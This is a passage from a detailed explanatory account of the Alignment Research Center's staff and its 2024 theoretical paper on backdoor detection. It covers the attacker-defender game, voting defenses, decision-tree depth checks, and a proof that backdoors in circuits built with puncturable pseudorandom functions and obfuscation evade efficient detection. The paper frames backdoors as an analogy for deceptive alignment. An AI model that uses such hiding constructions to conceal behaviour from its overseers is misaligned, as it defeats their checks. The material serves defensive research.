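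Before joining ARC, Neyman was a doctoral student at Columbia University under Tim Roughgarden. His thesis was about reasoning under uncertainty when information, communication or computation is limited. Heuristic estimation involves a similar difficulty, because the quantity being estimated would take too long to compute exactly. Neyman coauthored ARC's 2022 paper on the presumption of independence while he was still a student. He hurried to finish his thesis so that he could work on alignment, and defended it in January 2024.

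More people contributed to ARC's work on backdoors than are listed as authors. Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu wrote *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (2025), the conference version of the 2024 paper. They thank Thomas Read for finding one of the paper's examples and helping with proofs, and Dmitry Vaintrob for an earlier version of the results in an appendix. They also credit Neyman, Andrea Lincoln, Dávid Matolcsi, George Robinson and Jack Smith with contributions to the early stages. Robinson later appeared on ARC's staff as a full-time researcher and Lincoln as a research collaborator. Matolcsi left and later criticized ARC's agenda.

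The paper's learning theory and cryptography match Christiano's training, and its complexity theory is close to Lecomte's. None of the people thanked in the paper helped write any of the 30 works in its bibliography, so the cryptographers whose results it uses, including Goldwasser and her coauthors, probably had no direct part in it. ARC's researchers seem to have learned the cryptography mainly from published work, which is easier for people already trained in theory. ARC did not necessarily hire them for this purpose, since its hiring calls refer to heuristic arguments and neural networks, and the backdoor problem was one of several they could have worked on.

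### Two hiring pauses and two changes of leader

ARC paused hiring in January 2024 and expected to reopen in the second half of the year. By April, while hiring was still paused, its founder, Christiano, had left to work for the US government. The backdoor paper came out later that year. Christiano became technical lead at the US AI Safety Institute, which tested advanced AI models, and at its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

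Hilton led ARC in Christiano's absence. His MATS profile still listed him as executive director in December 2025, but an ARC team page from his time as leader lists him as president. The page names five full-time researchers: Hilton, Neyman, Lecomte, Robinson and Wu. The research collaborators listed there include Xu, Lincoln, Winer and Scott Aaronson, an old coauthor of Christiano's.

In the summer of 2026, Christiano announced in *Returning to ARC* that he was back as executive director, and he leads ARC as of October 2026. Hilton stayed on as vice president of research. Pages that name Hilton as ARC's head are out of date.

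When Christiano returned to ARC, he said its research would be his main focus for the next six months, though he was still working one day a week at the government center. In September he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and its Safety and Security Committee. As a government adviser, he recuses himself from all matters concerning OpenAI and all model evaluations. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) explained that he now sees a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI in the very near term, and believes OpenAI could significantly reduce it.

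### Working at ARC

In 2023 ARC's researchers mostly worked on problems alone and met an adviser about twice a week. They broke large questions into smaller ones, and ARC compared the work to academic research in pure mathematics or theoretical computer science. The whole group met weekly, often to discuss which questions to work on, and it wanted new members to help decide. In 2025 ARC put more emphasis on collaboration and estimated that a typical researcher spent about a quarter of their time on it.

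*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, a physicist's account of his two weeks there in 2025, gives a similar impression. He compared ARC to a university computer science lab, with individual projects and regular meetings about whatever was holding them up. ARC gave him small problems that suited his background in statistical physics. He called them "astonishingly concrete", and day to day he argued about combinatorics at a whiteboard.

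ARC worked in Constellation, a shared office that housed 15 to 20 AI safety organizations. The visitor deliberately sat at different tables at meals and found people there very open about their work. A small team in such an office can talk to many people besides its own members, though most of them work on other approaches to AI safety.

The visitor met Winer, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Institute for Advanced Study, at a workshop on AI and physics in New York. Soon afterward, Winer gave a talk at Yale about his work with ARC and suggested the visit that evening. Recruiting through personal contacts brings in people who don't follow AI safety closely. The visitor had stopped following it closely after 2022 and knew little of ARC's research beyond the idea of eliciting latent knowledge.

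### A small team that grew slowly

ARC had two researchers in early 2022 and three permanent theorists in June 2023. In 2025 it had four permanent team members and up to three temporary ones, according to its job posting *Researcher (expression of interest)*. Its later team page lists five full-time researchers. This growth was slow, given that ARC had hoped in 2022 to grow significantly within a few years. Turnover was also considerable. Of the three permanent theorists from June 2023, only Hilton was still working there full-time when ARC published that list.

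ARC paused hiring again in April 2025 and expected to resume around August. It also lowered its estimate of the share of visitors it would keep, from about half to between a third and a half. By then it was looking for a second group of recruits, with some theoretical training and some practical machine learning experience, but it was still working out how to test them.

These figures don't show whether ARC had trouble finding suitable people or preferred to stay small. Long visits let ARC see how candidates handle the kind of work they would be doing, which it can't learn from a three-hour test, but they also take up the time of the few researchers who can supervise visitors. When one person leaves a team of four, ARC loses a quarter of its permanent staff, along with knowledge of an agenda that exists partly in informal notes and conversation.

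ARC's later hiring relies even more on visits. It offers visiting positions year-round, usually for ten weeks, and says that most of its team members join this way. It sets significantly higher requirements for permanent positions without a visit. Most successful candidates have a strong background in mathematics, physics or computer science, and machine learning experience helps but is not required.

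Through MATS, ARC also supervises fellows earlier in their careers. They need the mathematical maturity of a strong undergraduate at a leading university and should be open to joining ARC full-time by September 2027. ARC prefers people who can do productive research without a formal problem statement, which a contest like the matrix prize does not test. Each fellow meets a mentor for at least an hour a week, and often two or three.

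When Christiano returned in 2026, he expected ARC to grow rapidly within months and planned another round of hiring for researchers. He also advertised for a chief of staff to take over management other than research direction, and for an engineer to lead the automation of ARC's own work. ARC's researchers already relied heavily on AI, and Christiano wanted better tools so that AI could take over as much of the technical work as possible.

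## 2024: a game between attacker and defender, with unlimited computation

In 2022 Christiano suggested backdoor detection as the first test of ARC's explanations. In September 2024, he and colleagues turned it into a formal game in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, and worked out roughly how often a defender with unlimited computing power can win. The conference Innovations in Theoretical Computer Science published the paper in 2025. In the winning strategy, the defender learns many new models from the suspect one and combines their outputs by vote, but this doesn't explain how the suspect model works.

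### Why the defender gets an input

Most earlier theory about backdoors assumed that the attacker corrupts part of a training dataset. ARC's attacker can replace the model with any other model of the same general kind. Goldwasser and her coauthors had already shown that static detection can fail against such an attacker, so ARC studied run-time detection by a defender who can read the whole model. Run-time detection is enough if the attacker has only one chance to change the model. For example, once Snoogle has delivered its loan model, the bank can add a check that screens every application.

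The averaging method from 2022 also works at run time, but it assumes that triggers are small and that answers change smoothly. ARC dropped both assumptions and instead restricted how the attacker gets a trigger.

### The rules

In the game, each input is a string of n bits and each model is a function that answers 0 or 1. (A model with longer outputs can be read one bit at a time.) All functions come from a class F that both players know, such as the networks with a particular architecture. The defender commits to a detection strategy, which the attacker knows, and then:

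1. The attacker picks a probability distribution D over inputs and an original function f from F.
2. A referee draws the trigger x\* at random from D.
3. The attacker sees x\* and picks a backdoored function f\* from F, such that f\*(x\*) ≠ f(x\*) but Pr[f\*(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε for a random x from D.
4. The referee flips a coin. On heads, the defender receives f and a new random input from D. On tails, the defender receives f\* and x\*.

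The defender wins by accepting on heads or rejecting on tails, so guessing wins half the time. If f\* breaks the rule in step 3, the defender wins on tails whatever they answer. The defender sees the function and can have as many random inputs from D as they like, with the function's answers to them. The class F is *ε-defendable* with confidence 1 − δ if some detection strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

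Suppose D describes the bank's usual loan applications and ε is one in a million. One randomly chosen applicant pays Snoogle to have the model decide their application wrongly. Snoogle can build a model especially for this applicant, but it must agree with the honest model on all but a millionth of applications. The bank then receives a model and an application, and has to decide whether this is the applicant who paid. It can't tell from the application alone, because the trigger comes from the same distribution as every other application, so it has to look for something odd in how the model processes it.

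ARC didn't want to assume anything about the original function or the distribution of inputs, so the game allows the honest model to be chosen to help the attacker, even though nobody does this in practice.

### Why the trigger comes second

Christiano and colleagues use a small example to show why the attacker must choose f before seeing the trigger. Let F contain, for each possible input a, the function that outputs 1 on a and 0 on every other input, and let all inputs be equally likely.

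If the attacker could see the trigger x\* first, they could let f be the function that outputs 1 only on x\*, and f\* the function that outputs 1 only on some other random input. These functions differ on just two of the 2ⁿ inputs. In effect, f already had a backdoor at x\* and the attacker removed it. Whether the coin lands heads or tails, the defender gets a function that outputs 1 on a random input, together with an unrelated random input, so no strategy can beat a coin toss.

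Under the actual rules, the attacker must commit to a function f that outputs 1 on an input a. The trigger x\* is almost certainly a different input, on which f outputs 0. Only one function in the class outputs 1 on x\*, so the attacker must use that one. The defender can reject whenever the function outputs 1 on the input they received. With 20-bit inputs, this strategy fails about one time in a million.

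### VC dimension and the theorem

The single-point functions are easy to defend because they leave the attacker almost no choice. The *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures how much choice a class of functions allows. A class *shatters* a set of inputs if it contains a function for every way of labeling them with zeros and ones. Its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters.

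The single-point functions have VC dimension 1, because they can give any one input either label, but none of them gives two inputs the label 1. The functions that output 1 on some interval of the number line and 0 elsewhere form a slightly richer class. An interval can contain both of two given numbers, either one alone, or neither, so this class shatters any two numbers. It can't shatter three, because no interval contains the outer two without the middle one, so its VC dimension is 2. The VC dimension of a neural network is similar to its number of parameters, according to ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post that accompanied the paper.

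Write d for the VC dimension of F. By the paper's Theorem 4.1, the best win rate that any detection strategy can guarantee is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The defender can therefore win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d, and only then.

The proof also gives explicit constants. Some strategy wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε against every attacker, while an attacker can hold any strategy to 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, or to 1/2 if that is larger. For d = 1,000, the bounds are:

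| Largest share of inputs changed (ε) | The defender can guarantee | The attacker can hold the defender to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 98.5% | 99.95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 85% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 50.05% |

When ε is 1 in 1,000, the defender's guarantee is no better than guessing, and no strategy could do much better. At 1 in 10,000, the proof leaves a wide gap between the two bounds. The guarantee beats guessing only when ε is below 1/(30d), which is 1 in 30,000 here.

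### How the attacker uses a shattered set

The attacker needs no cryptography for this. Suppose first that ε is at least 1/d. The attacker picks a set of d inputs that F shatters, makes them equally likely, and labels them at random. F contains a function f with those labels because it shatters the set. When the referee draws the trigger x\*, the attacker switches to a function in F that has the opposite label on x\* and the same labels on the rest of the set.

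With three inputs, for example, f might give the labels 0, 1, 1. If the trigger is the second input, f\* gives 0, 0, 1. The defender sees a random list of labels and a random position in the list. All 24 combinations are equally likely whether the coin came up heads or tails, so unlimited computing power doesn't help.

If ε is smaller, flipping one of d equally likely inputs would change too much. The attacker therefore gives d − 1 of the inputs a probability of only ε each, and puts the remaining probability on one safe input, which f always labels 0. The trigger is one of the rare inputs with probability p = (d − 1)ε. In that case the attacker flips its label as before, and the defender can only guess. If the trigger is the safe input, the attacker gives up the round. The defender's chance of winning is then at most

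(1 − p) + p/2 = 1 − p/2.

If d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, p is about 0.1 percent, so the attacker rarely gets a chance to act.

### How the defender can predict the original answer

Let f be the original function, f′ the function the defender receives, and x′ the input. If the defender knew f(x′), they could compare it with f′(x′). The two match if the coin landed heads and differ if it landed tails. The defender may not have f, but f′ agrees with f almost everywhere, so they can try to learn f from the values of f′ on random inputs.

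A 1994 journal article by David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth gives a method that uses a function's values on m − 1 random inputs to predict its value on one more. For any distribution and any class of VC dimension d, the prediction is wrong with probability at most d/m. Rubinstein (2006) notes that this bound is better by a logarithmic factor than bounds derived from the standard theory of learning. *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is Near-Optimal for the Prediction Model of Learning* (2001) shows that it can hardly be improved.

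The method lists every way that functions in F can label all m inputs. It connects two labelings with a line if they differ on exactly one input, and gives each line a direction. If the m − 1 known values leave the last one undecided, two connected labelings remain, and the method picks the one the line points to. If k lines point away from the true labeling, the prediction is wrong when the new input is one of the k inputs where the labelings joined by those lines differ, which happens with probability k/m. Haussler and his coauthors proved that the directions can be chosen so that k is at most d for every labeling.

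For the single-point functions, the diagram is a star, with the all-zeros labeling in the middle and a line from it to each labeling that has a single 1. If all lines point to the middle, the method predicts 0 whenever both 0 and 1 are possible. This is wrong only if the new input is the special one, which happens with probability 1/m.

### Small samples and many votes

The defender's samples come from f′, which may be the backdoored function. A sample that includes an input where f and f\* disagree could mislead the prediction. Larger samples are more likely to include such an input, but smaller ones make the prediction less accurate. ARC's defender uses samples of about 1/(5ε) inputs, so each sample has at most a one-in-five chance of containing such an input.

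So a single prediction could still be wrong about a fifth of the time. To reduce this error rate, the defender makes r predictions, each from an independent sample, and rejects if more than half of them differ from f′(x′).

When the coin lands heads, every sample is clean, and the probability that a prediction is wrong, averaged over inputs, is at most d/m. The majority prediction can therefore be wrong on at most 2d/m of inputs, since otherwise the average error would exceed d/m.

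On tails, the vote can fail in two ways:

- *Too many samples contain a disagreement.* Each does so with probability at most 1/5, independently of the others. The chance that a quarter or more of them do is at most e^(−r/200), which the defender can make as small as they like by adding votes.
- *Too many predictions would be wrong even with clean samples.* More votes don't help here, because x\* may be an input on which this kind of learning usually fails. But few inputs are that difficult. A quarter or more of the predictions can be wrong on at most 4d/m of inputs.

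The second bound depends on the trigger x\* being random. The referee draws x\* after the attacker has fixed f, so the attacker can't choose an input where f is hard to predict from clean samples. The attacker's later choice of f\* doesn't affect how hard f(x\*) is to predict from those samples.

Heads and tails are equally likely, so with enough votes the defender wins with probability of at least about

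½(1 − 2d/m) + ½(1 − 4d/m) = 1 − 3d/m.

For d = 1,000 and ε of one in a million, each sample contains 200,000 inputs. The defender fails at most 1 percent of the time on heads and 2 percent on tails, plus the small chance that too many samples contain a disagreement. With 2,000 votes, that chance is below one in 20,000, and the defender wins at least about 98.5 percent of the time overall. This takes 400 million answers from f′. Training a single model on 10 million answers would use far fewer, but the attacker could have changed about ten of them, and the new model might learn the backdoor too.

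ARC calls the strategy "distillation plus ensembling". Distillation means training a new model on the outputs of an old one, and an ensemble is a group of models that vote. When ε is small compared with 1/d, the attacker has to use a very strange function, and distillation tends to replace it with a more normal one. If F contained every possible function, flipping a single answer wouldn't make a function strange, so this defense wouldn't work.

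The theorem doesn't show that voting would catch Snoogle's signature backdoor from 2022. The game's trigger is drawn at random from ordinary applications, so it would almost never be one that contains a valid signature. The bound of d/m is an average over ordinary inputs, and relearned models might behave unpredictably on a signed application. On the other hand, ARC's attacker can redesign the model after seeing the trigger, whereas Snoogle plants its signature check before it knows which applications it will alter.

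### What unlimited computation is for

The method of Haussler and his coauthors takes exponential time because it searches through possible directions for the lines. In his talk *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, which has the same title as ARC's post, Hilton (2024) acknowledged that unlimited computation is unrealistic. He argued that the case is still worth studying because a faster technique can sometimes approximate a slow theoretical algorithm. Here the defender might train ordinary neural networks instead of using the optimal learner. The paper treats defenders with limited time separately, and its results for them depend on cryptography.

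Even with a fast learner, the theorem's requirements would be hard to meet for a large network. If the VC dimension is a billion, the guarantee is better than guessing only when ε is below one in 30 billion, and each vote then needs a sample of more than 6 billion inputs. ARC acknowledges that bounds based on VC dimension are notoriously weak for neural networks. Networks often learn from far fewer examples than these bounds require, so it is reasonable to hope that the defense, which consists of learning, would also need fewer, though the theorem doesn't establish this.

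### A strategy borrowed from data poisoning

The idea of voting came from *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022), which studies an adversary who wants a learner to make a mistake on a specific test example. The adversary knows the test example and can replace up to a fraction η of the n training examples. For instance, a loan applicant might tamper with a bank's training data so that its model approves his loan.

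Hanneke and colleagues' learner divides the data into about 7ηn parts, trains a separate model on each, and takes a majority vote. Each replaced example affects only one part, so the adversary can corrupt at most about a seventh of the models. If each model is trained with the method of Haussler and his coauthors, the error is at most a constant times ηd. Hanneke and colleagues also proved that, apart from trivial classes and constant factors, no learner can guarantee a lower error until the error reaches about 1 percent. They took the idea of dividing the data and voting from earlier work and contributed a more precise analysis.

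ARC's game has much the same structure as the one Hanneke and colleagues studied. In both, the target is chosen at random, and the adversary sees it before tampering. ARC's attacker changes the finished model instead of the data, so the defender can get new samples from the model and doesn't have to divide a fixed dataset. But the number of samples that contain a disagreement is then random, so ARC needed a probability bound, whereas Hanneke and colleagues could count the spoiled parts of the dataset.

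ARC wrote that its strategy was "essentially taken from" their learning theory paper, so for this theorem ARC supplied the game and adapted an existing proof to it. The cryptographers influenced this part of the work mainly by giving ARC a reason to study run-time detection.

### Drawing a nearby function instead

The 2024 version of the paper includes a second strategy, which the conference version leaves out for lack of space. Christiano and colleagues credit Dmitry Vaintrob with an earlier version of these results. The defender doesn't learn a new function from samples, but draws one at random from the neighborhood of f′ and rejects if it disagrees with f′ on x′. The probability of drawing a function h is proportional to

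P(h) · exp(−m · |h − f′|),

where |h − f′| is the share of inputs on which h and f′ differ, and P is a distribution over F that the defender chooses in advance. Physicists call this a Boltzmann distribution. The number m controls the size of the neighborhood, and a larger m keeps h closer to f′.

The neighborhood must be small enough that a typical h is close to f, but large enough that it hardly matters whether its center is f or f\*. The paper calls these requirements "accurate" and "secure". Security depends on how much the probability of any h changes when the center moves from f to f\*, which is by a factor of at most exp(2mε). With m = 1/ε, this is e², about 7.4. So if only one in a thousand functions drawn around f gives the wrong answer on x\*, at most about seven in a thousand drawn around f\* do, even though the attacker designed f\* with x\* in mind.

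For accuracy, the defender has to choose P well. One suitable choice is to draw m random inputs from D, pick one of the labelings that F allows for them, and take any function in F with those labels. The strategy then wins with probability at least

1 − O(dε · log(1/(dε)))

whichever f the attacker chooses. The logarithm makes this slightly worse than voting. With d = 1,000 and ε of one in a million, it adds a factor of about 7, and the paper shows that this kind of argument can't avoid it.

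ARC nevertheless considered this approach more promising for real backdoors. The defender needs only one draw and might be able to approximate it by adding random noise to the parameters of the model they already have, which would take much less computation than training many new ones. The averaging defense of 2022 adds noise to the input instead. ARC also hoped that such methods might detect a backdoor already present in f, since the neighborhood doesn't depend much on the exact function at its center. The theorem doesn't guarantee that either idea would work, because it covers only exact draws from the distribution and triggers that the referee picks at random.

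## 2024: what a defender with limited time can do

The voting defense depends on a prediction method that takes exponential time, so nobody could run it as written on a large model. Christiano and colleagues also worked out what a defender can do in polynomial time, which depends on the class of functions. If a computer can learn the class efficiently, the defender still wins. For general circuits, under cryptographic assumptions, the defender can do almost no better than guess at random. For decision trees, which reach an answer by a series of yes-or-no questions, the defender only has to count the questions.

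### Why efficient learning gives efficient defense

In 1984 Leslie Valiant proposed a model of learning now called *probably approximately correct*, or PAC, learning. The learner receives random inputs from a distribution D, each with its correct label f(x), but doesn't know D or the function f, except that f belongs to a class F. The learner also receives two small numbers, an error parameter a and a confidence parameter b, and has to return a hypothesis h. With probability at least 1 − b, this hypothesis must satisfy

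Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ a

for a new random x from D. The class is *efficiently PAC learnable* if a single learner achieves this for every f in F and every D, in time polynomial in 1/a, 1/b and the input length n. The hypothesis doesn't have to belong to F, but it must be quick to evaluate.

Intervals on the number line are easy to learn. The learner returns the shortest interval that contains every example labeled 1, so it can make mistakes only near the two ends of the true interval. It misclassifies more than a fraction a of inputs only if one of two end pieces, each with probability a/2, contains no examples. So (2/a) · ln(2/b) examples are enough to keep the chance of this at or below b. For 1 percent error with 99 percent confidence, that is about 1,060 examples.

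Definition 5.1 of the paper sets a similar standard for defense. A class is *efficiently defendable* if there is a polynomial p such that, whenever ε is below 1/p(n, 1/δ), some detection strategy wins ARC's game with probability at least 1 − δ in time polynomial in n and 1/δ. Without the condition on ε, almost no class would qualify, because even a defender with unlimited time fails when ε is large.

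By Corollary 5.2, every efficiently PAC learnable class is efficiently defendable. The defender votes as before, but makes each prediction with the efficient learner instead of the exponential method. Setting both of the learner's parameters to δ/12 keeps the chance of a wrong prediction to at most δ/6. By the earlier calculation, the defender's loss from wrong predictions is then at most 3 · δ/6 = δ/2. With slightly more than 200 · ln(1/δ) votes, the loss from samples that include changed inputs is also below δ/2.

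Each sample can be large enough to learn from and still probably contain none of the changed inputs, because the learner needs only polynomially many examples and the definition allows ε to be smaller than one over any chosen polynomial. For intervals and δ = 1 percent, the defender takes 922 votes, each based on about 18,700 examples. This requires ε to be below about 1 in 93,000 and uses about 17 million answers from the suspect function, which is a modest amount of computation.

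### Random functions that nobody can learn

The converse of Corollary 5.2 is false, at least in an idealized setting. A *random oracle* is an imaginary public function that assigns a fixed random bit to each string. Theorem 5.3 uses it to build a class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently PAC learnable. The class contains one function for each n-bit key K, and that function's value on x is the bit the oracle assigns to K followed by x. The class is like a table of coin tosses with 2ⁿ rows and 2ⁿ columns, in which each row is a function.

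Any two rows differ in about half their entries. With n = 20 and all inputs equally likely, the chance that two functions differ on less than a quarter of inputs is below 1 in 10^56,000, and there are only about 550 billion pairs. An attacker who may change at most a millionth of the answers therefore has no function to switch to. The attacker loses the round if the backdoor is invalid, so the defender can accept every time.

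The paper's proof treats the distribution of inputs as fixed before the coin tosses, but the game lets the attacker choose it afterward. For example, the attacker could concentrate it on inputs where two of the functions agree. This helps only with triggers on which those two functions differ, and the attacker would need other suitable functions for most other triggers. The theorem therefore probably holds, though the written proof doesn't cover this case.

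A learner sees examples from one row but doesn't know the key. In the proof, the learner has 1.5ⁿ steps, or about 3,300 for n = 20, so its output is one of at most 2^3,325 hypotheses, a number with about a thousand digits. Each has less than a 1 in 10^56,000 chance of matching a random function on three quarters of inputs, so almost certainly none of them does. The learner could also try to find the key by checking the examples against the oracle, but there are 2ⁿ keys to try.

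Christiano and colleagues found this example unsatisfying because the defender wins without detecting anything. In their improved version, each function in the class is one of the random functions with one input *special-cased*, meaning that the designer picks the input and sets its output by hand. The attacker can now always stay within the class by using the same random function and special-casing the trigger. The original and backdoored functions then differ on at most two inputs, the trigger and whichever input the original special-cased.

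The defender can find the special-cased input in the function's description and reject if it matches the input they received. When all inputs are equally likely, this raises a false alarm only once in 2ⁿ rounds on average. The class is impossible to learn efficiently, so this detection method is faster than any learner. It is faster because it uses the description, which a PAC learner is not given.

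Nobody can build a random oracle in practice. Tossing all the coins in advance and storing the results would take a table of 2^80 entries, or more than 10^24 bits, for n = 40. The natural replacement is a pseudorandom function, which has a short key and is quick to compute. Conjecture 5.4 is that, if one-way functions exist, some class of quickly computable functions is efficiently defendable but not efficiently PAC learnable.

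A pseudorandom function would be hard to learn, since anyone who could predict its values could tell it from a random one. But it might also be hard to defend, because two different keys can give almost the same function. Suppose a designer adds n bits to the key to specify one input, and flips the function's output on that input. An observer without the key would almost never find this input, so the function still looks random. Yet an attacker who changes those n bits changes the function on only two inputs. A defender who accepts every input would then fail, although this defender could read the flipped input from the key. Christiano and colleagues thought that adapting their proof "might not be too challenging", but they didn't do it.

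### Puncturing a key

For general circuits, the attacker can make reading the description useless to the defender. By Theorem 5.5, the class of polynomial-size Boolean circuits is not efficiently defendable if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation both exist. The proof uses a *puncturable* pseudorandom function, which has an extra operation for removing one input from its key. The punctured key still gives the correct value on every other input, but the value on the removed input looks random to an efficient observer who has only that key.

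A construction that Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali published in 1986 already allows this. It arranges strings in a tree with the key at the top. A pseudorandom generator stretches each string to twice its length, and the two halves become the two strings below it. The bits of an input give a path down the tree, with 0 for left and 1 for right, and the function's value comes from the string at the end of the path.

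To puncture the key at the input 101, the owner hands out the strings at positions 0, 11 and 100 instead of the key. The string at 0 gives the values for the four inputs that begin with 0, the string at 11 gives two more, and the string at 100 gives one. The holder can compute the function on these seven inputs but not on 101, which would require the string at 10 or the key. For inputs of n bits, the punctured key contains n strings, so it stays short.

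Three groups pointed out in 2013 and 2014 that one-way functions are enough to build puncturable pseudorandom functions. Goldwasser, who co-wrote the 2022 backdoor theorem, belonged to one of these groups, so she had also helped develop the tools that ARC now used on the problem. ARC's proof combines puncturing with iO, a standard technique that Amit Sahai and Brent Waters described in a 2014 paper.

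### The obfuscation theorem

The attacker makes all n-bit inputs equally likely. Let C_K be a circuit that computes a puncturable pseudorandom function with a random key K and a single output bit. The original function is its obfuscated form:

f = iO(C_K).

When the trigger x\* arrives, the attacker punctures K at x\* and writes a circuit that uses the punctured key everywhere else. On x\* itself, the circuit returns a stored bit, which is the opposite of the correct value. The attacker then obfuscates this circuit:

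f\* = iO( the circuit that outputs 1 − C_K(x\*) if x = x\*, and otherwise computes C_K(x) from the punctured key ).

The two functions disagree only on x\*, so ε is 2⁻ⁿ, the smallest it can be when all inputs are equally likely. The defender receives either f with a random input x, or f\* with x\*. To show that no efficient defender can tell these pairs apart, the proof introduces a third circuit f̃. It is identical to f\* before obfuscation except that its stored bit is the correct value, C_K(x\*). The proof then goes from one pair to the other in three steps:

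1. *From (f, x) to (f, x\*).* The attacker chose f before the referee drew the trigger, so x and x\* are both random inputs with no connection to f. The two pairs have exactly the same distribution.
2. *From (f, x\*) to (f̃, x\*).* Both circuits compute the same function, since the punctured key is correct everywhere except x\*, and the stored bit is correct there. With the circuits padded to equal size, iO makes their obfuscated forms indistinguishable, even to an observer who knows x\*.
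3. *From (f̃, x\*) to (f\*, x\*).* The circuits differ only in the stored bit. Suppose somebody could tell them apart. Given x\*, the punctured key and a bit that is either C_K(x\*) or random, anyone could store that bit in the circuit, obfuscate the result and ask this person which circuit it is. The answers would help tell the true value from a random bit, which puncturing rules out. The argument needs the obfuscator to be efficient, because whoever makes this test has to run it.

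Each step changes the defender's behavior by at most a negligible amount, so the total change is negligible too. The defender therefore wins with probability at most 1/2 plus a negligible amount. A defender who won 51 percent of the time at every input length would break either the obfuscator or the pseudorandom function.

The third step is needed because iO protects only circuits that agree on every input. It also goes further than the puzzle argument in ARC's 2022 paper, where anyone who had the solution could run the circuit on it and see the wrong answer. ARC's defender has the trigger and can run f\* on it, so the output must not look suspicious. A pseudorandom function meets this requirement because nobody without the key can tell whether it should output 0 or 1 on a given input.

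A defender with unlimited computing power could almost always detect the backdoor. Suppose the circuits take a million bits to describe and the inputs have 128 bits. The class then has at most 2^1,000,000 functions, so its VC dimension is at most a million. By the explicit constants in Theorem 4.1, the voting defense would fail less than once in 10^31 rounds. The circuit contains the information needed to detect the backdoor, but no efficient defender can extract it.

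Christiano and colleagues pointed out that researchers had already found such a gap for adversarial examples, where defense is possible in principle but too hard to compute. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) reports a related result for a game with a fixed distribution. The paper gives a defense that works for any task with bounded VC dimension, and uses different cryptographic tools to construct an attack that rules out a defense. ARC's attacker has more freedom because they also choose the distribution.

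The original function in the theorem is an obfuscated pseudorandom function, which is useless for judging loans, so the theorem doesn't show that Snoogle could hide a backdoor of this kind in a useful loan model. The function has to be unpredictable, because a defender who could learn it from examples would notice the wrong answer on the trigger. ARC's game allows such functions, so this example is enough to prove the theorem for the whole class of circuits. The theorem doesn't settle whether a defender could detect backdoors in a class without such functions.

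The result also depends on the key staying secret. A defender who knew K could compute C_K on the input and compare its output with the suspect function's. ARC added that a *private* puncturable pseudorandom function, whose punctured key also hides which input its owner removed, might be enough for the construction.

### Counting the questions in a decision tree

A *decision tree* over n-bit inputs starts with a question about one bit. The answer leads to another question or to a leaf, which gives the output, 0 or 1. A tree's size is its number of leaves. The paper considers trees of polynomial size and assumes that all inputs are equally likely.

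Christiano and colleagues didn't know of an efficient way to learn such trees from random examples alone. But a learner who can ask for a tree's value on any input can learn it efficiently, and the defender can compute these values because they have the tree. The voting method therefore already gives an efficient defense. However, the known learning algorithms generally need at least as many values as the input has bits, while the defense in Theorem 6.1 only requires evaluating the tree on the suspect input.

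The defender follows the input to its leaf and counts the distinct bits that the tree asked about on the way, which is the leaf's *depth*. For trees with at most s leaves, the defender rejects if

2^(−depth) ≤ δ/s

and otherwise accepts. This strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ whenever ε is below δ²/s².

If s = 1,024 and δ = 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.1 percent, the defender rejects when the input reaches a leaf at depth 20 or more. A random input reaches any particular leaf at depth 20 with probability 2⁻²⁰, since 20 of its bits have to match, and deeper leaves are even less likely. The tree has at most 1,024 leaves, so the defender rejects an honest tree with probability at most 1,024 · 2⁻²⁰, which equals δ.

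Now suppose the attacker has inserted a backdoor. The original tree f and the backdoored tree f\* each take the trigger x\* to some leaf, and the two leaves give different answers. Any input that matches x\* on all the bits along both paths reaches the same two leaves, so the trees disagree on it too. The number of such bits is at most the sum of the two depths, which gives

2^(−depth in f − depth in f\*) ≤ ε.

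If ε is 2⁻⁴⁰, the two depths must add up to at least 40. The referee picks the trigger at random after the attacker has chosen f, so f takes it to a leaf at depth 19 or less at least 99.9 percent of the time. The backdoored tree f\* must then take it to a leaf at depth 21 or more, and the defender rejects. If the trigger's leaf in f is at depth 10, its leaf in f\* must be at depth 30 or more. Appendix D requires ε to be strictly below δ²/s², which here is 2⁻⁴⁰, but its argument also works when ε equals that value.

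A backdoor in a tree has to single out very few inputs, which takes many questions. The attacker can't hide these questions by shrinking or rearranging f\*, because the inequality holds for any two trees. Repeating a question doesn't help either, since the defender counts only distinct bits.

The depth check needs a much smaller ε than voting does. With 64-bit inputs, trees of this size have a VC dimension of at most about 9,200, so for any ε below about 1 in 140 million, a defender with unlimited time would win 99.9 percent of the time by voting. The depth check needs an ε of about 1 in a trillion.

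The independence of the bits also matters. If some bits usually agree, testing them all may single out far fewer or far more inputs than you would expect from the depth. The paper suggests that similar checks would probably work for other functions that are constant over large regions, and perhaps for other distributions, but it doesn't prove this.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), by Goldwasser and three coauthors, gives a reason to expect that fast defenses need some help of this kind. It considers defenders who can only query a suspect model and want to produce a clean one. It argues that if their method has to work for every distribution, they gain nothing over learning from random examples. The depth check relies on a particular distribution and also reads the tree itself.

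### Mechanistic defenses and Thomas Read's formula

Christiano and colleagues call the depth check a *mechanistic* defense because it examines how the tree computes its answer on the given input, without running it on any other input. The check is a small, provable case of the mechanistic anomaly detection that ARC proposed in 2022.

This is easy for decision trees because each input follows a single path whose probability is simple to calculate. A *Boolean formula* combines its input bits with AND, OR and NOT gates, and every gate affects the computation on every input. The defender could try a similar check on a formula by calculating, for each gate, how often a random input would produce the same pattern of values entering that gate, and rejecting if any pattern is extremely rare.

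Thomas Read found a backdoor that this check misses. The original formula outputs 1 when the last two bits are both 1:

f = xₙ AND xₙ₋₁.

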